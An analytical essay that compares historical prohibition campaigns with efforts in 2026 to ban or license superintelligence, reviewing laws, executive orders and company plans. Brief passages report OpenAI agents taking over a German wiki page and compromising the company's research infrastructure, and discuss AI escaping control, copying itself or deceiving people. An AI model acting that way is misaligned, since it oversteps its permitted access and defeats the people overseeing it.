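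In November 2006, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, so Norway's foreign minister invited willing states to Oslo. At the Oslo meeting in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008, while Japan, Romania and Poland declined. The talks, known as the Oslo Process, continued in Lima, Vienna and Wellington and ended in Dublin, where 107 states adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008.

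The negotiators worked quickly partly because they framed the question as a humanitarian one. *Banning Evil* describes how they began with what the weapons did to people and left technical points such as weight limits to the end. Earlier talks had got stuck on proposals to make submunitions more reliable. Norway also had some credibility because it had suspended the use of its own cluster munitions, even though they made up 40 percent of its arsenal and supposedly had a failure rate below one percent. Around 200 organizations campaigned together, and hundreds of their members lobbied delegates in Dublin.

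Britain, which had used the weapons often, decided to sign, as did France, Germany and Japan. China, Russia, the United States, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil did not join. Finland withdrew its support because it feared a Russian attack.

Garcia cautioned that the new regime perhaps lacked the criminal-law element. The convention requires its members to impose penal sanctions for what it prohibits. But the people who fire cluster munitions are mostly soldiers acting under orders, and a government that has kept the weapons lawful will not prosecute them. The regime therefore resembles stage four inside the member states, while several large military powers still treat the weapons as legitimate.

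Garcia expected the stigma to make up for this. She wrote that the convention had created a code of conduct reaching far beyond its members, and that countries wanting the moral high ground were "highly unlikely" ever to use the weapons again. Her prediction has held for members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any state party since 2008. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) reports that 42 states parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 179 million submunitions.

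The ban on cluster munitions has failed among states outside the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the second-highest annual total on record, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Some 927 of these casualties were in Ukraine. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and in 2026 both it and Türkiye disclosed plans for more. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but production has since resumed under an American contract.

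Ukraine and the United States presented the war as a defence of international law, so indifference to moral standing does not explain their conduct, even if it might explain that of Russia and Myanmar.

Lithuania is a harder case for Garcia because it had accepted the norm and then gave it up. Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban* recounts that the country began to consider leaving after the American transfers started. Parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions* reports the defence minister's argument that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use, and that armies now used modern and safer versions more responsibly. The second claim treats cluster munitions as a problem again rather than an evil,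 which suggests that a frightened government can reverse redefinition.

Forty-seven countries condemned the withdrawal, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. This is some evidence that the norm still matters to those who hold it. No other state has left. The convention has 112 parties, most recently Vanuatu, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. But new members are joining more slowly, according to an official review paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026).

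### Sponsors, speed and holdouts

The dates below are approximate, particularly for redefinition, which has no clear beginning in any of these cases.

| | Atlantic slave trade | Drugs | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Britain | United States | Norway, with other smaller states |
| Redefinition | 1772 to 1807 | About 1870 to 1909 | Mainly 2005 to 2007, after decades of criticism |
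| Campaign for a wider ban | 1807 to early 1840s | 1909 to 1961 | From 2006; treaty text agreed in 2008 |
| Criminalization | From the early 1840s | From 1961 | Partial, among members, from 2010 |
| Residual enforcement | By the late 1860s | Not reached | Not reached |
| Did the main practitioners join? | Yes, often under pressure | Yes, nearly all states | Some; the largest producers did not |

In all three cases, campaigners outside government found a state willing to sponsor their cause, and that state had a practical or diplomatic reason to bring in others. Britain abandoned a trade it dominated and Norway gave up a large part of its arsenal, but the United States had only a marginal interest in opium. Buxton quotes the judgement that American policy "required little sacrifice from Americans" while demanding a great deal from others. A sponsor need not be a leading practitioner, although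 Britain's decision immediately removed about half of the slave trade's shipping, and the American decision could not have a comparable effect on opium.

Only the ban on cluster munitions followed a shock event in the usual sense, a disaster caused by the activity itself. The prohibitions of the slave trade and drugs advanced when wars changed governments' interests and campaigners had a proposal ready. Campaigners were also prepared when Lebanon was bombed, whereas the far greater bombing of Laos had produced no ban. The AI incidents of 2026 may therefore not start a prohibition by themselves.

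The cluster munitions convention was the quickest treaty to complete and had the most important absentees. The Oslo Process, which produced it, finished in under two years and went ahead without most of the major producers. Britain spent decades bringing the other slaving powers into its treaties, and the United States got the drug convention it wanted only after half a century and two world wars. Whether the slower course was better depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty among willing states can destroy their stockpiles and protect some civilians, as the cluster munitions convention has done. It does much less where one holdout's weapons give its neighbours a reason to want the same ones, as Finland decided in 2008 and Lithuania in 2024.

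## Can the stages be used on a case that is still unfolding?

Nadelmann knew how most of his cases had turned out when he sorted them into stages, and Garcia applied the scheme to cluster munitions four years after states agreed on a treaty. Nobody knows how the dispute over superintelligence will turn out. This makes some weaknesses of stage models serious, though they hardly matter for a finished case.

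### Campaigns that failed

Nadelmann wanted to explain how global prohibition regimes arise, so he mostly studied activities that had come under one. His cases show that a campaign usually came before a prohibition, but not how often campaigns succeed. Estimating that would require a list of every campaign for a worldwide ban, including those that collapsed early and left little trace.

Nadelmann made no forecast. He wrote that stage four begins only "if" the proponents succeed, and he discussed the failed attempt to spread alcohol prohibition. But one failure and a handful of successes don't show how often such campaigns succeed.

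The alcohol campaign had looked promising. Tyrrell, in *Prohibition, American Cultural Expansion, and the New Hegemony in the 1920s*, calls it an "ignominious failure" but thinks conditions between 1917 and 1919 were as favourable as they would ever be. In 1911 the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, an American organization, had proclaimed the goal of putting prohibition into the basic law of every nation. In 1919 American and Canadian groups founded the World League against Alcoholism, which held conferences in two countries, opened a London office and sent speakers abroad. Iceland already had prohibition, Finland was about to adopt it, and Norway had banned drinks stronger than 12 percent.

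The League even had the practical motive Nadelmann describes. Once smugglers began to undermine the American ban, the League's secretary, Ernest Cherrington, argued that campaigning in Europe would force the liquor trade to defend itself there instead of concentrating its money on the United States. Tyrrell attributes the failure to anti-American feeling, class and cultural opposition, and bad press about how prohibition was working in America.

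Other campaigns go on for years without winning or collapsing. For more than a decade, activists have sought a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In the current talks, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, government experts had from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an agreement "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", so they did not have to settle even whether it would be legally binding. One proposal would ban the weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, but states disagreed about which weapons belonged in which group.

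*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action" to regulate the weapons. Regulation is less than the campaigners had asked for. A campaign like this has clearly reached stage three, but Nadelmann's description offers no way to tell whether it is progressing slowly or has stalled for good.

Finnemore and Sikkink partly explain why some campaigns do better. They note that many of the same people organized the campaigns against slavery and alcohol and for women's suffrage, and only the campaign against alcohol failed to win over enough states. They draw on work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, which found that norms spread most easily when they provide for legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if few steps separate the cause from the harm. Norms against smoking, for example, may have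 gained strength when people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders.

Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, did not accept this. He argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states never banned. If Keck and Sikkink are right, though, superintelligence is a difficult case for campaigners. The harm they fear would fall on bystanders everywhere, but many disputed steps lie between training a model and anyone's death.

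### Overlap, timing and reversal

A government can be at different stages on closely related activities. Martinez notes in *Slave Trade on Trial* that Britain and the United States separated the slave trade from slavery itself, which remained legal in the British Empire for decades after the ban on the trade. In 1806 President Jefferson urged Congress to withdraw American citizens from the slave trade, which he called a violation of human rights, while slavery was still legal in much of the country. A government could similarly forbid work on superintelligence while subsidizing the rest of frontier AI. It is therefore important to define the activity narrowly before assigning it a stage.

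Countries also differ within a stage. Levine places drug laws on a continuum from heavy criminalization to decriminalization, and a single stage number for the whole world hides these differences.

*Defining Crimes in a Global Age* takes the criticism further and treats criminalization as a loop. National officials reinterpret an international rule when they apply it, and their practice then influences the next international rule. The article lists four causes: people disagree about what the problem is, legal wording is vague, laws contain contradictory aims, and the people who write global norms seldom carry them out. Disagreement about the problem already affects AI, because someone who regards superintelligence as an unsafe product will want a different law from someone who regards it as a threat to human survival.

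The best reply is that Nadelmann was describing the world as a whole, which can broadly move from tolerance to criminal law even if every country gets there differently. This seems fair for the slave trade. The reply is weaker while only a few governments have acted, because one country's departure from the pattern may then be most of the evidence.

Nadelmann also gave no durations. The campaign stage lasted about two years for cluster munitions, more than thirty for the Atlantic slave trade and about fifty for drugs, which is too wide a range to forecast from. Speed matters more for superintelligence than for his cases, even if, as his defenders could argue, he was describing only the order of events. A ban on the slave trade that came forty years late still spared people from enslavement, but a ban on building superintelligence might be nearly useless once somebody had built it, at least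 if the ban's advocates are right about the danger.

Finally, a prohibition can weaken. The Eighteenth Amendment, which imposed Prohibition in the United States, is the only constitutional amendment the country has ever repealed, as Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* points out. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty is a more recent example. Nadelmann's five stages run in one direction, but his argument doesn't rule out a return to an earlier one, and the same stage markers can record it. For example, whatever campaigners are saying, a parliament that repeals a criminal law has moved its country back.

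### The norm life cycle

Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) group Nadelmann's pattern with other early models of how norms develop, which later research has moved on from. The best known is the "life cycle" proposed in 1998 by Finnemore and Sikkink, who tried to explain what drives each of its three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. They need an organization to work from, and usually international rules that specify what counts as a violation. In the second stage, the cascade, states that have accepted the norm use praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions to press the others to join. Governments join partly to look legitimate at home and abroad, to belong, or to be well thought of. In the third stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most people have with women's right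 to vote.

A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls women's rights convention, twenty states had accepted women's suffrage, roughly a third of those then existing. Another 48 countries followed in the next twenty years. Support for banning anti-personnel land mines reached 60 states, again about a third, in May 1997, and by December 124 had signed the treaty. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that they ratified it, but the December ceremony was for signatures.) Today a third would be about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members.

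Their hypothesis concerns which states adopt the norm as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to banning land mines because both produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela.

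The life cycle roughly fits Nadelmann's scheme. Emergence covers most of his stages two and three, and the cascade matches the move into stage four. Internalization has no exact equivalent, because it is about what people believe, while Nadelmann's stage five is about how much of the activity remains. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately keep a norm's strength separate from states' behaviour so that they can ask whether one affects the other.

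They also add a sign that Nadelmann does not provide. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but many later adopters faced no such pressure. If governments began to outlaw superintelligence without a domestic campaign against it, that would be better evidence of a cascade than another large demonstration in a country that already had a movement.

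However, the one-third figure is a weak basis for prediction. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and admit that scholars cannot explain why norms tip or predict when one will. They suggest treating a treaty's entry into force as a rough sign that a norm has reached critical mass, but negotiators choose how many ratifications that takes, and for the cluster munitions convention they chose thirty. Well over a third of the world's states have now joined that convention, but the largest producers of the weapons still have not.

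Their claim that a cascade does not need every critical state also applies poorly to superintelligence. The land-mine ban spread without the United States and still protected people elsewhere. But one holdout that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban, even if the other 192 members of the United Nations complied.

### Banning something ahead of its use

Stage one normally describes an established practice. In 1800, for example, the slave trade already had millions of victims, and anyone could visit a slave ship. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so it has no settled uses and no victims who can testify. For now, states are accepting or rejecting the attempt to build it. Campaigners can point to harm from existing AI, but they have to argue that something much worse will follow.

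The closest precedent for banning something because of expected harm is the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but made little headway because most governments knew nothing of the weapons and took them for science fiction. The campaigners had no victims to point to, so a 1994 Red Cross pamphlet compared the lasers to the poison gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early the next year, companies advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and officials found it harder to dismiss the threat as remote. The American Defense Department reversed its position and cancelled its research programme.

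States adopted the protocol banning blinding laser weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, according to the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 ratifications by July 2024. The Red Cross statement in Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* says this was the first time since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield.

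In 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It argued that the two campaigns shared concerns, including threats to civilians, the risk that the weapons would spread, and the need to protect legitimate uses of the technology.

The law professor Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, disagreed. She accepted that the laser ban had worked, and noted that no state had ever used the weapons in armed conflict. But she thought it had worked because states gave up so little. They knew what the lasers could do, could still dazzle enemy troops temporarily, and could keep using lasers for aiming even if these sometimes blinded people by accident. She combined her own historical analysis with a similar study by Sean Watts to list twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example,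 it helps if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, resembles something already regulated, or is not yet part of any state's armed forces, and if the ban is narrow and violations are detectable. She found that only one of the twelve, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

Most of Crootof's traits count against a ban on superintelligence too. People want to build it because they expect it to do what nothing else can, and no similar technology has been regulated. Violations might be easier to detect than with autonomous weapons, since training the largest models takes big data centres, whereas inspectors cannot easily see how much autonomy a drone has. It also helps that no army has superintelligence, though some have less capable AI.

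A technology's usefulness can also lead a state to support a ban. In 1899, states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which Britain refused to ratify. By 1907, Britain wanted to extend the ban because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy were making progress in aeronautics and opposed the extension, so the ban lapsed. A country that expects to fall behind its rivals in a technology has some reason to want a ban, but those rivals then have a reason to refuse.

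The laser protocol is also a limited precedent. It forbids states to use or transfer the weapons, but not to research, manufacture or possess them. It does not call for a worldwide criminal law of the kind Nadelmann had in mind. By 1995 the lasers were close to production, so governments were banning the use of something whose effects they understood. Campaigners against superintelligence want to forbid its creation, because they fear that people might lose control of it before anyone decides to use it.

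Chemical weapons show that a ban on use can grow into a ban on production, but in their case this took almost a century. In 1899 most of the states at the first Hague peace conference agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate, Admiral Mahan, objected that nobody could show that shells which did not yet exist were inhumane. Armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibited production and possession and gave an international organization intrusive inspection powers. The early rule did not prevent the harm, but it gave later negotiators something to build on. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence do not expect a second chance if an early rule fails.

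### Which work would a ban forbid?

The laser protocol defines precisely what it bans. It covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as an irreversible loss of sight to worse than 20/200 on an eye test. At 20/200, a person has to stand 20 feet from something that a normal eye can make out at 200 feet. A ban on superintelligence lacks any such measure. Nobody knows which of the models now in development, if any, will lead to superintelligence, so a law that merely forbids it leaves a laboratory unsure whether its present work is legal.

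In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the pseudonymous blogger tsvibt (2024) suggests that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perhaps rely on a fuzzy definition, since courts use such definitions all the time. AGI usually means AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. tsvibt also suggests that a clearer proposal might give supporters something to rally around, offer researchers who feel trapped in a race a way to stop together, and reassure people who work on other kinds of AI.

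Some proposals define prohibited AI as AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025) argues on legal grounds that a rule which depends on that outcome cannot apply until it is too late to enforce. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague terms because society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and because the threat of prison discourages people from coming close to breaking the law.

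Hernandez expects a ban on AGI to resemble the European Union's AI Act instead, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems but not from building them internally, and punishes violations mainly with fines. Companies would then have their lawyers look for loopholes, as they do with tax law. She thinks companies avoid perhaps 80 percent of what tax law was meant to achieve, and that a ban on AGI that worked so badly would be unacceptable.

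Her objection is strongest against definitions that mention extinction. Superintelligence is defined by performance on cognitive tasks, so somebody could at least test for it before a catastrophe. But a developer would normally have to build the system before anyone could test it, so a ban on building it still needs a threshold that applies earlier in development.

Hernandez takes her remedy from nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's capacity to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures are not all prohibitions, though she implies they are. Inspectors use the first two to judge whether enough material for a bomb could be missing, and the third comes from an export-control arrangement. But the figures support her main point, that officials can act on a quantity before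 anyone has a weapon. For AI, she suggests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with developers liable for crossing them even unintentionally. Her illustrative examples are a model's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

Others think she expects too much of campaigners. *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, a reply to her post, draws a comparison with the American ban on assault weapons. Supporters called it an "assault rifle ban", while the statute defined in detail what it covered, including magazines that could hold more than ten rounds or be easily converted to do so. The reply is right that a slogan doesn't need to include the legal definition. But the statute also supports Hernandez's fear of evasion, since manufacturers kept selling similar rifles without the features it listed.

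Lawmakers could instead limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company can estimate this in advance, and inspectors can look for the chips and electricity it requires. Hernandez expects policymakers to choose such a limit because it is easy to measure, but considers it too blunt. As developers learn to get more from the same amount of calculation, a fixed limit will let through increasingly capable models, and it may also catch a large model that poses little danger. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that miss their purpose in this way, and *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* mentions compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI" as proxies that can have this problem.

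A law could also forbid a process. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, in return for equal access to the world's computer chips. Such a ban would not require predicting what a finished model could do, but someone would still have to decide how much AI help in designing the next model counts as self-improvement.

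None of these substitutes is precise, but a treaty can combine several. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, and adds lists of named substances for inspectors to check. A ban on superintelligence could likewise state its purpose broadly, use compute to decide which projects inspectors visit, and use capability tests to decide which ones must stop. This would answer part of the lawyers' objection. It would also forbid some work that would never have led to superintelligence, and the less of this work the law forbids, the more it depends on tests that may miss something.

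### Judging a case before it ends

While a case is still unfolding, it is safest to judge each stage marker on its own evidence and to assess states separately from campaigners. A petition with many signatures can show that a campaign exists, but not that any government has given up the activity. A licensing law shows that a government sees a problem, but it also makes the permitted work more respectable. Even within one government, a legislator's bill, a minister's speech and a law in force are very different kinds of evidence. It also helps to check which activity each law or declaration covers, since a limit on one use of AI may not restrict the attempt to build superintelligence.

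A stage describes what people and governments have done so far, but it can't be used to predict what they will do next. In 1921 an observer would have placed alcohol prohibition at stage three, because an international organization supported it and several countries had national bans, but the United States repealed its ban in 1933.

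## Do states still treat building superintelligence as legitimate?

No state makes it a crime to build superintelligence or to train an AI model above some level of capability. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that no country had a law specifically on superintelligence, although there were proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. The American proposal was still a bill on 19 November, when Del Schlangen attacked it in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

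### What the law allows

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has come closest to claiming that a ban already exists. He said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes developing a frontier language model there illegal. The lawyer John Buyers, whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. Those who copy without permission risk a lawsuit from the owners, but probably not prosecution. Getty Images' suit against the developer Stability AI came closest to testing the law, but Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that any had taken place in Britain.

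Copyright law also applies regardless of a model's capabilities. A developer with enough licences could build superintelligence in Britain without infringing copyright, while a student who trained a weak model on pirated novels might be liable. Narayan was explaining why he would not introduce a bill, and the government had already said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

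The American bill would create a real criminal offence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. People who tried to get round the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill would make work that large companies now do openly a serious crime.

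Senator Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass soon in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The British proposal is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

American officials also could not easily act without Congress. An older memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that a full system for licensing the creation of frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a statute. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left little room to regulate open-weight models, whose developers publish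 the trained parameters for anyone to download.

### Governments as customers and investors

In Nadelmann's terms, states are mostly abettors of frontier AI. Companies build the models, and governments help with money, land, electricity and contracts.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That month President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of power, and to open federal land to them. In December 2025 he signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflict with his lighter approach to regulation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The government also runs a programme to promote AI exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want the programme to be a tool of economic statecraft and worry that it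 will merely approve deals the industry would make anyway.

Other governments have announced large sums too. The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" (data centres large enough to train the most capable models). The next month, China's planning agency announced a state venture fund, which it hoped would draw about 1 trillion yuan into AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund.

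Much of this is private money that governments hope to attract, and the programmes concern AI in general. For example, China's State Council has set targets for how widely people use AI, and much of a European gigafactory's computing time may go to drug research. But a government can help pay for computers that somebody else could use to build superintelligence, even if it doesn't want superintelligence itself.

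The American government has gone further by changing its official term for AI. On 29 September 2026, a week after announcing the new name at the United Nations, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".

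The new name, "super intelligence", covers AI of every kind, so it does not prove that the United States wants a system that outperforms people at everything. It does complicate drafting a ban, because American officials now use almost the same word for an office chatbot that campaigners use for a threat to human survival. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. If the definition is broad, Congress may need a different term for whatever it wants to forbid.

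### Companies that announce the goal

OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

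An automated researcher need not be superintelligent, but OpenAI wants it to help improve later models. The company presents the effort as progress toward recursive self-improvement, which many people expect to be the shortest route to superintelligence. Other companies name the goal directly. Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan for reaching artificial superintelligence in September 2025.

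People who feared prosecution for building superintelligence would not normally publish a timetable for it or put the word in their company's name. OpenAI has been less open about its accidents. Fortune reported that evidence had just emerged of a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. OpenAI evidently found the accident more embarrassing than its goal of building superintelligence.

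### Caution or moral objection?

Governments have set some limits on frontier AI. Whether these limits could be the start of a moral prohibition depends on whom they protect and what reasons officials give for them.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorizes a compulsory licence for developing or releasing new models.

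Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model.

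OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at first. It did so at the government's request but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the order says. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump. But Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, had already called the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The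 administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner was still asking which models it covered in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Even if Conner is right about licensing, the government was controlling the release of models. Neither the June order nor the framework as he describes it requires a company to stop training a model or using it internally, which is the activity that most worries supporters of a ban.

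The reasons officials gave call for caution. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the June order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The export-control order was aimed at foreigners, and on its face Americans could have kept using the same models. This resembles a stage one government licensing raids on foreign ships while punishing raids on its own. Controls on selling advanced chips to China follow the same reasoning, since American officials wanted a rival to have less of a technology they wanted more of themselves. In a passage LawAI quotes, they wrote that they wanted to "limit the PRC's ability" to obtain such chips or further develop AI for uses contrary to American interests.

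The European Union's AI Act is harder to explain as caution toward a rival. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which people can put to use, and not for the models inside them.

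These duties protect the general public, and the EU's code of practice for meeting them includes loss of control among the risks companies should assess. They therefore go beyond the bargains and caution of stage one and may be early evidence that officials see a problem. But they regulate the work rather than prohibit it. A company may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, but it doesn't need permission to continue. The duties would not apply to a company that built superintelligence in California and never offered it in Europe.

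### Bans on uses of AI

The EU forbids some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as scraping photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

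None of this stops anyone from developing more capable AI. A company can't sell a nudification app in the EU, but engineers can still improve the image models that such an app could be built on. Similarly, laws against forging banknotes leave people free to design better printers. In the United States, Trump's June order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes it listed, on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, likewise apply to what a person does with a tool.

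Banning a use works when the harm comes from someone choosing to misuse something, because the threat of punishment may deter them. It would do little about a system that escaped its makers' control before anyone chose to misuse it. Bans on uses may even make the rest of the industry more respectable, since legislators who outlaw the worst products can say they have dealt with the abuses.

These bans do show that governments will prohibit AI products when the victims are easy to identify and the harm is direct, as Keck and Sikkink's work would suggest. For example, a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude picture of her can quickly explain the harm to a legislator.

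### Has legitimacy begun to weaken?

The heads of AI companies are still welcome among heads of government. On 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department's order, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat with Trump at a meeting of G7 countries and AI business leaders in Evian, France. Cappelletti reports that a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. People who make this argument may accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but they think their country must not lose it to a rival.

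There are also signs of doubt, some from the companies. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". In the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

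OpenAI's figures also show that such restraint may achieve little. In August it restricted work on its newest model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers switched to other permitted models, whose increased use made up about 85 percent of the loss. Nadelmann's smugglers responded similarly to bans, moving to another country when one government prohibited their trade.

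Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders bill, under which people could go to prison for building superintelligence, which both companies hope to build. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A few public bodies have started to take the danger seriously without condemning the work. For example, the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026) lists "AI exceeding human control" among the subjects a committee must consider, along with the economic opportunities.

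Industry leaders who ask for rules are harder to interpret. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI are at odds with Trump because he resists more government oversight. They may be admitting that the work is too dangerous for companies to supervise alone, or they may want the respectability a licence would give it.

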